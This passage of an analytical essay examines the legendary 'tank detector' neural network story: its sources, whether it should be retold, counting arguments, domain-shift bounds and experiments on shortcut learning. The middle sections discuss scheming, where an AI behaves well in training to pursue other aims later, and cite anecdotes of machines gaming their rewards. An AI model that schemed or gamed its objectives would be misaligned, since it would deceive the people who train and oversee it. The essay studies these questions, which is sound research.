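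It is also uncertain whether Fredkin's talk matches Kanal's project. Fredkin remembered a random net that learned by training, whereas Kanal wrote that his group had set its weights by statistical methods rather than by repeated training. Other groups were doing similar work. *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), which the CIA released in 2005, describes a program that adjusted its weights after each error until it classified every training picture correctly. Its users ran it on tanks and various backgrounds, among other subjects. They had few examples of each class, mostly tested the program on its training pictures, and listed a target's surroundings among the things they still had to check. These conditions could easily have led to a mistake like the one in the story, but they are not evidence that anyone made it. Another declassified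 file, *Report on Perceptron ((Sanitized) and Conflex (Sanitized)) Concerning Automated Image Recognition*, mentions Air Force support for one programme and the end of Navy funding for another.

Whichever talk Fredkin attended, his question could easily have been retold as fact. The Dreyfuses' article introduces the episode as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications", connectionism being the approach to AI that uses neural networks. Hubert Dreyfus's 1992 book *What Computers Still Can't Do* tells the story in nearly the same words but omits "the legend of", as Jeff Kaufman noticed in a blog post, *Detecting Tanks* (2015). Branwen found a similar change in the retelling of a more recent story. In 2016 researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, to find out whether people would spot the fault. By June 2017 a writer was describing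 the fault as an accident.

### Minsky's version

Minsky's interview is the best evidence that the event happened, because he worked in AI from its beginnings and told the tank story as fact. Web of Stories recorded the interview in January 2011. He began with a case he had seen himself. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron, an early kind of neural network, to distinguish sheet music of Bach's chorales from that of chorales by students at the local conservatory. Minsky looked through the pages and saw that one set had single whole notes in a bottom corner of each page, while the other, he thought, usually had four quarter notes there. The friend checked and found that the perceptron had been using this difference.

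Minsky then said that "a similar thing happened here in the United States" and told the tank story. In his version, one set of pictures was slightly darker because someone had developed the two rolls of film differently, not because of the weather. The perceptron was measuring the total amount of light.

The Bach case has a witness, an explanation of how he found the fault and a colleague who confirmed it. Minsky gives no names or date for the tank story, places the work only at "one of our research institutions", and does not claim to have been there. Branwen therefore treats his account as one more retelling. According to a recollection Branwen collected, Minsky was already telling a version at MIT in about 1997, and said that the results were classified, as Kanal's were. Fredkin was also a professor at MIT by the early 1970s, so Minsky could have heard the story from him. This makes Minsky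 a poor independent witness to the tanks, though it doesn't show that he was wrong.

He is a better witness to the general type of failure. If his memory of the Bach scores was accurate, an early network did learn a shortcut feature, and its maker did not notice until somebody else looked at the data. But he was speaking decades later, did not name his friend, and did not say whether the machine had passed a test on scores it had not seen.

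### How much the silence proves

The case against the story relies heavily on the lack of a source. In *Detecting Tanks*, Kaufman reasoned that many people would have worked on such a project, yet nobody had come forward to correct the record. He also distrusted the story because it lets listeners feel superior to experts, and because even the earliest tellers called it a legend, although he thought it could have happened only five or ten years before 1992. He withdrew this dating in 2017, after a reader pointed him to Kanal and Randall's paper. If the event happened in the early 1960s, witnesses could have forgotten it or died in the thirty years before the story appeared in print.

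Secrecy or embarrassment could also explain the silence. Minsky (2011), in *Why we should publish failures in AI research*, complained that people in his field hardly ever publish failed experiments. He pointed out that researchers who do might lose the company funding their work.

The lack of a first-hand record is weaker evidence against the event if a real event would probably have left none. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the story initially seems as likely to be true as false. If a real event would have had a 10 per cent chance of leaving no first-hand record, the lack of one lowers the probability that it happened to 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. If secrecy and embarrassment raise that chance to 60 per cent, the probability falls only to 0.6/1.6, or about 38 per cent. The story is probably false in both cases, but there is much more room for doubt in the second.

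Branwen calls the story "definitely not real as usually told" in one place and says in another that it probably never happened. The firmer wording suits the full story, with its 200 photographs and the Pentagon handing the network back, because the versions contradict one another and the most detailed ones came later. A smaller claim, that some network of the 1960s sorted pictures of tanks by their brightness, is much harder to dismiss. Fredkin suspected it, Minsky asserted it, and the surviving records neither confirm it nor rule it out. The evidence on that claim supports little more than saying that it probably never happened, and a single declassified report could overturn that conclusion.

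### What earlier tellers concluded

The people who told the story before Yudkowsky drew different lessons from it. The Dreyfuses used it in an argument about similarity. They pointed out that an intelligence-test question asking for the next item in a series always has more than one possible answer. Most people share a sense of which answer is simple and reasonable, but a network may not. When it groups things in an unexpected way, one can equally well say that it failed to generalise or that it was using a different definition of the category all along. The Dreyfuses concluded that a network would need the size, architecture, initial connections and even the socialisation of a human brain to generalise as people do.

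Goodacre and his colleagues treated the story as a warning about sampling. Their rule was "garbage in, garbage out", and they advised choosing training and test examples that cover all the relevant variation. Pereira made a similar diagnosis the same year and added that the problem affects any model fitted to data, including the decision trees and statistical models that people were already using.

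Fraser thought the story showed that nobody can understand a trained network with more than a few dozen neurons. Its owners could not tell whether it had memorised its inputs or was "cheating" in some other way. He gave the example of investors who hesitate to let a network predict the stock market, however good its early results. His claim depends on the tools people have for looking inside a network, and those tools have improved. In 2017 two developers, Henderson and Rothe, quoted Yudkowsky's version of the story as a reason for building a program that shows which parts of a picture affect a network's answer. Branwen reports that when they tested a network on a photograph of a tank, hiding the treads affected the network's answer but hiding the sky did not.

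These lessons lead to different remedies. Goodacre would want researchers to collect better pictures, and Fraser would want them to be wary of networks they cannot analyse. The Dreyfuses doubted that any network very unlike a brain would sort things as people do. The story is consistent with all three lessons, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

The Dreyfuses published much of Yudkowsky's case for underdetermination well over a decade before his chapter. They argued that the examples do not settle which category a network learns and that the network's construction matters. They saw a lack of intelligence in the network's odd choice, whereas Yudkowsky thought a machine far more intelligent than people could make the same choice. He also applied the story to machines that act on what they learn, and his premises about growing power and resistance to correction made the story part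 of an argument about extinction.

### What a verified case would prove

If someone found the missing report and it matched Yudkowsky's version exactly, that one example would be enough to prove three things. A network can learn to recognize the weather when its makers want it to recognize tanks, competent people can miss the mistake, and the network can pass a held-out test despite it.

Even if the story were true, it would not show how often such failures happen. A thorough search would eventually find a case if half of all such projects failed this way, and might still find one if only one in ten thousand did. To estimate the rate, someone would need to know how many similar projects there had been and how many had gone well, and the usual sources distort both numbers. People retell a funny failure and forget the detector that worked, while the journals, if Minsky was right, are full of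 successes.

Branwen accepts that networks sometimes learn from flawed data and lists several real cases, but he thinks the problem is neither very common nor very serious. If it were, he argues, people would have many real examples of systems that turned out to be useless for this reason, and would not need to repeat a fifty-year-old fiction. Like the argument from silence about the tanks, this argument works only if failed projects usually become known, and Minsky gave a reason to think that they do not.

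Even a perfectly documented failure from 1963 would be weak evidence about whether a modern image network would learn to detect clouds instead of tanks. A network's inductive bias depends on how people build and train it, and Branwen doubts that a more modern network would make this mistake. Engineers commonly standardise the brightness of their pictures and randomly lighten or darken them during training. They also tend to start from a network already trained on a million varied photographs, which strongly biases it towards using edges and shapes.

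### Evidence, illustration and thought experiment

Whether it matters that the story is true depends on how an argument uses it. As evidence, it supports a claim only if the event happened. As an illustration, it helps readers understand a claim supported on other grounds, and an invented case can do this as well as a real one if it represents the claim fairly. As a thought experiment, it gives readers a set of assumptions from which to work out what would follow.

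Philosophers of science disagree about how thought experiments teach us anything. A standard example is Galileo's argument against the old belief that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. If a light stone is tied to a heavy one, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair also weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should fall faster. The argument shows, without a physical experiment, that the belief leads to a contradiction.

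John Norton, a philosopher of physics, has argued since the 1990s that a thought experiment is just an argument with picturesque details. He thinks one can always rewrite it as premises and a conclusion, and that it deserves exactly as much trust as the rewritten version. James Robert Brown disagrees, holding that a few thought experiments, including Galileo's, let people grasp a law of nature directly, without inferring it from premises or new observations. Tamar Gendler makes the more modest claim that picturing a particular case can lead people to reorganise what they already believe in a way that a list of premises would not. Michael Bishop notes that Einstein and Niels Bohr analysed the same imaginary clock in a box and reached opposite conclusions, so he thinks the thought experiment cannot be identical with either man's argument.

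The tank story is easy to rewrite in Norton's way, because Yudkowsky's example of the two designers already contains the argument. A designer who wanted a network to detect tanks and one who wanted it to detect clouds could use the same photographs and labels. The argument doesn't depend on the Army or the Pentagon, and it would work just as well with cats and carpets in place of tanks and clouds.

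Gendler's view helps explain why people keep using the tank example anyway. Someone who knows that a file contains pictures of tanks may find it hard to see the pictures any other way, and the clouds make the rival rule visible at once. But even on Brown's view, the most generous to thought experiments, no one could learn from this one how often engineers make such mistakes, since that is a fact about engineers and not a law of nature. The imagined case also cannot show which rule a real network would pick, because the person telling it decides that the network learns clouds and could just as easily decide that it learns tanks.

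One way to test whether a premise of Yudkowsky's argument depends on the tank story being true is to replace "once upon a time" with "suppose". If the premise then has less support, the story was serving as evidence, and a documented case has to take its place. Otherwise, the story was serving as an illustration or a thought experiment, and its truth does not matter.

Yudkowsky's example of the two designers works even if the tank story is false, because he presented the example as an imagined case from the start. His footnote's claim that failures of this type are a major real-world consideration for people who build neural networks does need real cases, since an imagined network that learned to detect the weather gives no reason to think that real networks often do.

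### Whether to go on telling it

Fraser conceded that the story might be apocryphal but added that "it doesn't really matter", because it illustrated the problem perfectly. Others have taken the same view. In a 2003 technical report on detecting musical pitch, David Gerhard called the story probably apocryphal but said that it described a true difficulty with neural networks. Rugg and Whitby both recounted it at length after saying that it was, or probably was, a legend.

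This defence is reasonable if the story is only an illustration, but Fraser also used it to argue that nobody can work out what a large trained network is doing. The detail that supports his claim is that the Pentagon's results baffled everyone for a long time. If somebody invented that detail, it is not evidence that real networks are hard to understand. They may well be, but Fraser would need other evidence to show it.

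Branwen thinks people should stop telling the story. He argues that discussions of AI risk already draw too much on fiction, such as the *Terminator* films, and need higher standards of evidence. Listeners also can't learn from a legend how common or serious the problem is. Researchers who build tools to find such faults can't use it either, because they need real faulty networks to test their tools on.

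Branwen also worries that the story breeds complacency. Readers could come away thinking that neural networks are toys that fail as soon as they leave the laboratory, and that their failures will be obvious, even amusing, once someone compares the photographs. Some real failures are much harder to understand. He points to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network that works well on ordinary ones.

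Branwen's last objection is that the story draws attention to the wrong danger. He argues that problems caused by flawed data tend to be self-limiting, because a system's mistakes in use give its makers new examples with which to correct it. He is more worried about systems with the wrong goal, which become more harmful as they get better at pursuing it. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is closer to philosophical failure than to the technical failure in the story. But Branwen's argument depends on the mistakes becoming visible while people can still correct them. Yudkowsky denies this for a powerful AI in his fourth and sixth premises, so the argument holds for tank detectors but doesn't settle the matter for the systems Yudkowsky had in mind.

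Branwen's proposed replacements need checking too. He lists many machines that did what their makers rewarded instead of what their makers wanted. Many of the examples come from published papers, but others are anecdotes, including one about a NASA mission-planning program whose best plan supposedly involved killing two-thirds of the crew. Three more come from the AI researcher Alex Irpan, who says that they are second-hand and that he has not seen videos of any of them. Stories like these could easily spread as the tank story did.

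Admitting that the story may be false helps only if people keep the admission when they retell it. Dreyfus's book shows how quickly it can disappear, even between two works by the same author. Starting with "suppose" is safer, because it presents the story as hypothetical, and nobody who repeats it that way can mistake it for a report. This deals with most of Branwen's objections, but not his worry about complacency, because even the imagined version ends with people finding the fault and laughing about it.

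## What mathematics shows without any story

Counting alone is enough to prove the first two premises of Yudkowsky's argument, that several rules fit the training set and that a held-out set from the same source may not distinguish between them.

### Counting the rules that fit

If we describe each photograph by three yes/no attributes (whether it has a tank in it, whether the sky is cloudy and whether the ground is hilly), there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of photograph. In machine learning, a concept is a rule that counts each kind as either in or out, so there are 2⁸ = 256 concepts.

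Suppose that tanks and clouds always appear together in the researchers' photographs, as in the story, while hills appear in some photographs with tanks and some without. The photographs then cover only four of the eight kinds: tanks under cloud and empty woods in sunshine, each with and without hills. Their labels don't determine the answer for the other four kinds, so 2⁴ = 16 concepts agree with every label. For each of those other kinds, such as a tank on a sunny hillside, 8 of the 16 concepts give "yes" and 8 give "no", so a learner with no preference among concepts would have learned nothing about tanks in sunshine.

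This establishes premise 1, and the same count establishes premise 2. A held-out set from the researchers' own collection contains only the four kinds of photograph that already have labels, so it eliminates none of the 16 concepts, however large it is.

With n yes/no attributes there are 2ⁿ kinds of object and 2^(2ⁿ) concepts. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* uses the example of a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side. Such an image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits, and 2^(2^65,536) concepts that sort them into "yes" and "no". Each labelled image halves the number of concepts that still fit, so the story's 200 photographs would reduce the exponent from 2^65,536 to 2^65,536 − 200. A learner that gave every concept equal weight would have to see every possible image before it could settle on one.

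Real learners search far fewer concepts. Yudkowsky's earlier post *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* illustrates how much this helps, with an example adapted from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*. A program has to learn which days are good for tennis. Each day is described by its sky (sunny, cloudy or rainy) and by three attributes with two values each: temperature, humidity and wind. This gives 24 kinds of day and 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible concepts. If the program is limited to rules that fix some attributes and leave the rest open, such as "warm and humid, whatever the sky and wind", it has only 109 concepts to choose from, including the rule that no day is good.

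With forty yes/no attributes, a program restricted in this way could find the right rule from about 64 examples, if each example ruled out half of the remaining concepts. An unrestricted program would need more than a trillion. But the restricted program can't represent "sunny or warm", so if that is the right rule, it can't learn it from any amount of data.

### Two features and four rules

The tank case is simpler without the hills. There are then four kinds of photograph, and the training set contains only two. The labels for those two fit 2² = 4 rules, because a rule could give either label to each of the other two kinds.

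| Kind of photograph | In the training set | "Tank" | "Cloud" | "Both" | "Either" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, cloudy | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No tank, sunny | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Tank, sunny | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| No tank, cloudy | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Score when all four kinds are equally common | | 100% | 50% | 75% | 75% |

The last row gives each rule's score on new photographs in which tanks and clouds vary independently and each appears half the time. The cloud rule is right half the time, when tanks and clouds are both present or both absent. It is the only one of the four rules that performs at chance, as the network in the story did. A network that had learned "both" would have missed only the tanks in sunshine, and the Pentagon might have taken it for a mediocre tank detector that needed more training.

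The tennis program is restricted to rules that fix some attributes and leave the rest open. The same restriction here would rule out "either" but leave "tank", "cloud" and "both". Restricting the rules reduces the number of examples a learner needs, but it helps with the tank problem only if it happens to remove the wrong rules and keep the right one.

### What the held-out test certifies

The researchers' test still gave evidence about the network's error rate on photographs from the same source. If that rate is p, the probability of no mistakes on 100 independent photographs from that source is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is a little under 5 per cent at p = 0.03. A perfect score on 100 photographs therefore lets the researchers conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below about 3 per cent. A perfect score on 1,000 would lower the limit to about 0.3 per cent.

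This conclusion is correct even for a network that has learned the cloud rule, because such a network makes almost no errors on photographs from the researchers' source. The calculation did not cover the Pentagon's photographs, so the Pentagon's result does not contradict it.

It also matters that the cases are independent. Suppose the photographers went out on only two days, one cloudy and one sunny, and photographs from the same day are so alike that each day counts as a single case. The researchers would then have two independent cases instead of 100. Two successes are compatible, at the same level of confidence, with an error rate as high as 78 per cent, because (1 − 0.78)² is about 0.05. Splitting the photographs at random into training and held-out sets would hide this problem, since both sets would contain photographs from both days.

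### How much a change of conditions can cost

Yudkowsky's claim that "the slightest difference in context" removes any statistical guarantee is too strong if taken literally, because a small enough difference weakens the guarantee only slightly.

The relevant measure is the total variation distance between two sets of conditions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes it informally as the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the two assign to the same event. It runs from 0, when the conditions are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. Now take a fixed rule, and assume that the correct label for any given photograph stays the same. "The rule gets this photograph wrong" is itself an event. Its probability therefore cannot differ between the old conditions and the new ones by more than the total variation distance, so

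error in new conditions ≤ error in old conditions + total variation distance.

In the two-feature case, the distance equals the share of new photographs in which tank and cloud don't match, provided that tanks still appear in half of the photographs and the mismatches are split evenly between sunny tanks and cloudy woods. If 2 per cent of the photographs are mismatched, the distance is 0.02 and the cloud rule gets 2 per cent wrong. If the features vary independently, the distance is 0.5 and the cloud rule gets half wrong. The cloud rule's error rate equals the bound in both cases, so no tighter bound would hold for every rule.

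The researchers can combine this with their perfect test score, which puts the old error rate below about 3 per cent. If they also knew that the distance was at most 0.02, they could promise the Pentagon an error rate below about 5 per cent. With a distance of 0.5, they could promise only an error rate below about 53 per cent, which is useless for finding tanks.

The literature on learning under changed conditions contains a looser form of the same result. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) proves a bound with an extra term for any change in the correct labels. Its measure of distance is twice the total variation distance. This measure equals 1 in the tank case, so the bound only limits the error rate to at most 100 per cent. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) removes the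 factor of two. It also presents a refined bound that separates errors on cases the old and new conditions share, which the old test limits, from errors on cases that never occurred before, where one has to assume that the rule is always wrong. Half of the Pentagon's photographs are of kinds the researchers had never seen, which gives 0.5 again.

Yudkowsky's warning is much closer to the truth in practice than in theory, for two reasons that Ben-David and colleagues give. Nobody can estimate the total variation distance accurately from a finite sample unless they already know a good deal about the conditions. The distance also counts every difference, including those that don't affect the rule. Suppose the Pentagon's camera left a faint mark in the corner of every picture. No picture in the old collection has that mark, so the distance is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, even though a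 person would barely notice the mark and a good tank detector might ignore it.

Ben-David and colleagues proposed a measure that avoids both problems. It looks only at the rules a learner might adopt, and asks how much more often any two of them disagree in the new conditions than in the old. In the tank case, the tank and cloud rules never disagree on the researchers' photographs but disagree on half of the Pentagon's. The difference is 0.5. The bound adds this to the rule's old error, which is 0, and to the combined error of the best single rule for both conditions, which is also 0 because the tank rule works in both. (A further term, which shrinks as the samples grow, covers sampling error.)

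Estimating this measure requires photographs from both conditions but no labels. The Army's researchers could have asked the Pentagon for a few hundred unlabelled pictures and looked for systematic differences from their own. This is impossible under premise 5, because people cannot collect samples of the choices a superintelligent AI will face in advance.

### Grue, bias and no free lunch

The idea is older than the tank story. The philosopher Nelson Goodman published its best-known form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using an invented colour word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims give different predictions for emeralds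 first examined after that date. The tank story has the same structure, with weather in place of the date.

Goodman showed that preferring "green" to "grue" for its simplicity depends on the language one starts with. In English, the definition of "grue" mentions a date, which makes "green" look simpler. But let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and otherwise green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and otherwise bleen, so "green" would seem contrived to them. Goodman's own solution was that people rightly trust words with a long record of use in past predictions, a record that a machine doesn't automatically share.

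Tom Mitchell brought the problem into machine learning in a 1980 technical report, "The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations". He used "bias" to mean any basis for choosing one generalisation over another, other than consistency with the training examples. He argued that a learner without bias has no grounds for going beyond the examples it has seen. The count with hills is an example, since 16 concepts fitted and they split evenly over every open kind. Mitchell therefore saw bias as necessary, and he wanted researchers to choose their biases deliberately and state them openly.

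In the 1990s the mathematician and computer scientist David Wolpert proved the no-free-lunch theorems. They show that every learning method does equally well on cases outside its training set, averaged over all possible correct rules with equal weight. For example, suppose the designers were equally likely to have wanted any of the four rules in the table. On the two kinds of photograph missing from training, a network that learned the cloud rule would score 0 per cent if they wanted "tank", 100 per cent if they wanted "cloud", and 50 per cent if they wanted "both" or "either", which averages to 50 per cent. A network that learned any other rule in the table would have the same average.

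Wolpert's result depends on giving equal weight to every way of sorting the images. In practice, people want tank detectors far more often than they want most of the 2^(2^65,536) possible sortings, nearly all of which look like random noise. A learning method can do very well on the problems people care about and correspondingly badly on problems nobody will ever set. The theorem rules out a method that works for every conceivable purpose, but it leaves open whether an ordinary network suits ordinary purposes.

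### Whether a count predicts failure

The mathematics so far shows that wrong rules exist and that neither the training set nor the usual test can exclude them, but not that a network will learn one. Even if most of the rules that fit the training set are wrong, it doesn't follow that a network will probably learn a wrong one, because the mathematics does not show that each fitting rule is equally likely to be learned.

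Alex Turner, an AI researcher, made this objection in a 2024 comment on *Magical Categories*, alongside a quick test on a language model. He thought the post implicitly relied on the vast number of concepts to suggest that learning would generalise badly. He considered such arguments evidently wrong, or at least irrelevant, and thought Yudkowsky had been too pessimistic about inductive bias.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) gives the fullest version of this criticism. It answers Joe Carlsmith's report on "scheming", in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. One argument Carlsmith discussed was that training will probably produce a schemer, because many different goals would lead an AI to scheme and few would make it honest.

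Belrose and Pope replied with a parody argument for the false conclusion that networks should nearly always memorise their training set. Many more rules memorise the set and behave arbitrarily elsewhere than carry over to new cases. They counted the possibilities for a network that did learn to add four-digit numbers, after training on 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the examples. The share of these functions that would get even half of the remaining problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute.

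Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on other data, as shown by an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues that Belrose and Pope cite. The experimenters changed the training procedure to reward a network for failing on data outside its training set. They obtained networks with nearly perfect training scores and test scores below 53 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5 per cent. It avoided the bad networks even though their weights were often quite close to those of the good ones.

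This is strong evidence against predicting what a network learns by counting functions, but weaker evidence against the tank argument. In the addition example and in Goldstein's, the network passes a test on new cases of the same general kind as its training set, and so does the network in the tank story. Ordinary training evidently tends to produce networks that learn real regularities rather than memorise lists, but the tank rule and the cloud rule are both real regularities.

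Belrose and Pope also address the choice between two real regularities, using an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at small black dots, which in its pond are nearly always flies. Fodor asked whether evolution had made the frog aim at flies or at dots, and thought natural selection could not settle the question. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no precise fact about the frog's aim, and that evolution and training need only produce systems that behave correctly in every situation they are likely to encounter. Even if Belrose and Pope are right about aims, what the Army's network will output for a tank in sunshine is a separate question about behaviour. If the network is likely to encounter sunny tanks after training but the training data contained none, training had no chance to correct its output for them.

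### Counting networks instead of functions

Some defenders of counting arguments conceded that nobody should count functions. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, said that his own arguments had always concerned the number of ways to implement a rule. Suppose a program has 8 million bits of memory. A list of memorised answers might fill half of them, leaving 4 million bits that can take any value, so 2^4,000,000 programs contain that list. A simple rule might need only 1,000 bits, leaving 7,999,000 free, so 2^7,999,000 programs implement it. This count strongly favours the simple rule, so the parody no longer works.

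A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* concluded that counting arguments and simplicity arguments are two forms of the same argument. A simpler rule leaves more of the specification free, so more specifications produce it. The commenter thought the argument for scheming still held after this correction, because "pursue some goal or other" is a shorter specification than "pursue helpfulness".

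Turner agreed that counting the settings of a network's weights makes more sense than counting functions, but said it is much harder because it requires knowing how a particular network design turns weights into behaviour. He thought nobody understood that well enough to say how many settings would produce a schemer. Belrose also doubted that conclusions about idealised computer programs carry over to networks that learn by small adjustments to their weights.

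*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, traces the disagreement to Bertrand's paradox. Suppose an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and someone draws a straight line across the circle at random. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how one chooses the line, and "at random" does not specify a method. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the line's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

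The tank case has the same ambiguity. If the four fitting rules are equally likely, the cloud rule has a probability of 1/4. If the network is instead equally likely to use "tank only", "cloud only" or "tank and cloud together" as its features, the cloud rule has a probability of 1/3. Neither figure is based on how networks learn.

One commenter on the 2026 post objected that almost any way of describing possible AIs will make friendly ones a tiny fraction, unless somebody writes friendliness into the description. The post's author replied that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet a selection process that reliably produces legs turned out not to be hard to find. The author still thinks such counts provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how people actually train AI systems.

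Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this dispute. In *Magical Categories* he used the count of concepts to show that learning is "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias", and he wrote that this bias "may not" match what the user has in mind. The count supports that wording, because it shows that a network's preferences among the rules that fit the data almost entirely determine which one it learns, and that nothing in the data guarantees those preferences are the right ones. Turner's criticism is fair when aimed at a reader who takes "may not" to mean "almost certainly will not", though the essay's tone encourages that reading. For instance, Yudkowsky ridiculed the idea of building a chess program by training a network on examples of winning and losing play, and Stockfish, a leading chess program, now uses a trained network to judge positions.

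### Why networks prefer some rules

Recent theory has begun to describe networks' biases toward some concepts over others, which the counts leave out. Chris Mingard and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2025) studied small networks that sort objects with seven yes/no attributes. There are 128 such objects and 2¹²⁸ concepts. When the researchers set a network's weights at random, before any training, simple concepts came up far more often than complicated ones. This bias was strong enough to offset the exponentially greater number of complicated concepts. When the researchers weakened the bias by changing how they chose the random weights, the trained networks generalised less well when the correct rule was simple.

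Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher, made a similar argument in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). The tennis program has a hard restriction, because it cannot represent most concepts. Wilson describes large networks as having a soft restriction, because they can represent an enormous range of rules but tend to learn the simpler ones that fit the data. This would explain why networks with more than enough capacity to memorise their training sets usually don't just memorise them.

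Belrose and Pope went further, arguing that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise the way humans want, since otherwise it would have no economic value. A critic replied that the bias can hardly depend on human wishes as such. Engineers have learned to guess how a network will generalise, and when one generalises badly they change the data and try again, so the products that reach the market are the ones for which this worked.

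A preference for simple rules would probably not have helped the Army. A program can measure a photograph's brightness by adding up its pixel values, which is about as simple as a rule for images can be. Finding a camouflaged tank is more complicated, because the tank may appear at any size, at any angle and half behind a tree. If both rules fit every training photograph, a network that favors simple rules would tend to learn brightness, and therefore the weather, instead of tanks. Experiments have to measure how strongly real image networks favor simple rules.

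## Experiments and documented cases with image classifiers

Researchers have used several methods to look for shortcut features in image networks. Some train the same network many times and compare the copies, some plant a shortcut, and others test a trained network on images from a new hospital and measure how much worse it does. The main results date from 2011 to 2024, so they describe earlier networks, and today's may do better or worse.

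### Copies that differ only in their random numbers

The argument about the two designers did not cover the random numbers used to start training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested how much those numbers matter. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Their accuracy on held-out photographs was almost identical, averaging 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

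The researchers then ran stress tests, using pictures that differ from the training set in a chosen way. ImageNet-C consists of the held-out photographs with added damage such as blur. ObjectNet shows familiar kinds of object in varied settings and positions. The researchers also tested BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million pictures, and made 30 copies by repeating only the last stage of training. The table gives each network's average score, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

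| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied about twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict how well it would handle damaged ones. On average, any two copies disagreed on about 51 per cent of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with about 25 per cent of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

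This is the closest experimental test of Yudkowsky's first two premises, and it supports both. One training set led to many different rules, and results on the held-out set could not be used to tell which of them would perform best under new conditions. The test used real photographs and widely used networks, while those in the counting argument were imaginary.

But the differences between copies were much smaller than the losses they shared. Pixelation took about 56 points off the average ResNet-50 score, while most copies stayed within a few points of one another. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure that can look alike from outside. In the first, a shortcut feature improves the held-out score, so every well-trained copy will use it. In the second, several rules fit the data equally well, and different copies may settle on different ones. The tank story is of the second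 kind, because a true tank detector would also have scored 100 per cent. Even so, a strong enough preference for simple rules could have led every copy of the Army's network to detect clouds instead of tanks.

The team repeated the experiment with networks designed for clinics. They made ten copies of one that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training set than on the standard test. Two copies gave about equally reliable probabilities of disease on the four familiar cameras, but their reliability differed markedly on the fifth. The evidence was weaker for a network for skin conditions, because only one skin type showed extra variation that was hard to explain by chance. A clinic that installs such a network gets one copy and cannot learn from the standard test whether that copy suits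 its camera.

### A shortcut planted on purpose

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) describes a deliberately flawed wolf classifier that later writers mistook for an accident. The researchers chose 20 photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of a network Google had already trained. It labelled 60 further pictures as "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

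The experiment tested whether 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a course in machine learning, would notice that the classifier was relying on snow. They first saw ten of its answers, two of which were wrong. It had called a husky in snow a wolf, and a wolf without snow a husky. Ten of the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The researchers then showed them which parts of each picture had most influenced the answer. After that, only 3 students trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow.

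Planting a shortcut in the training set proves that a classifier can learn one, but not how often training sets contain them. The students' answers are more useful evidence for the argument, because more than a third of them trusted a classifier that had learned the wrong rule, even after seeing both of its telltale mistakes. However, the sample was small, and the same students answered the questions twice, so some may have thought of the snow only because the researchers asked again.

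Ribeiro and colleagues also studied an accidental shortcut in text instead of pictures. Their classifier had to tell messages in an online discussion group about Christianity from messages in one about atheism. It classified 94.0 per cent of held-out messages correctly, but only 57.3 per cent of 1,638 web pages on the same subjects, where guessing would get about half right. The messages contained headers and senders' names that indicated the right group but didn't help classify the web pages. When the researchers removed many such features by hand, the held-out score fell to 88.6 per cent and the web-page score rose to 69.0. Anyone who chose between the two classifiers by held-out score would therefore have picked the one that did worse on the web pages. The shortcut accounts for only part of the loss, since the cleaned classifier still scored almost 20 points lower on the web pages than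 on held-out messages.

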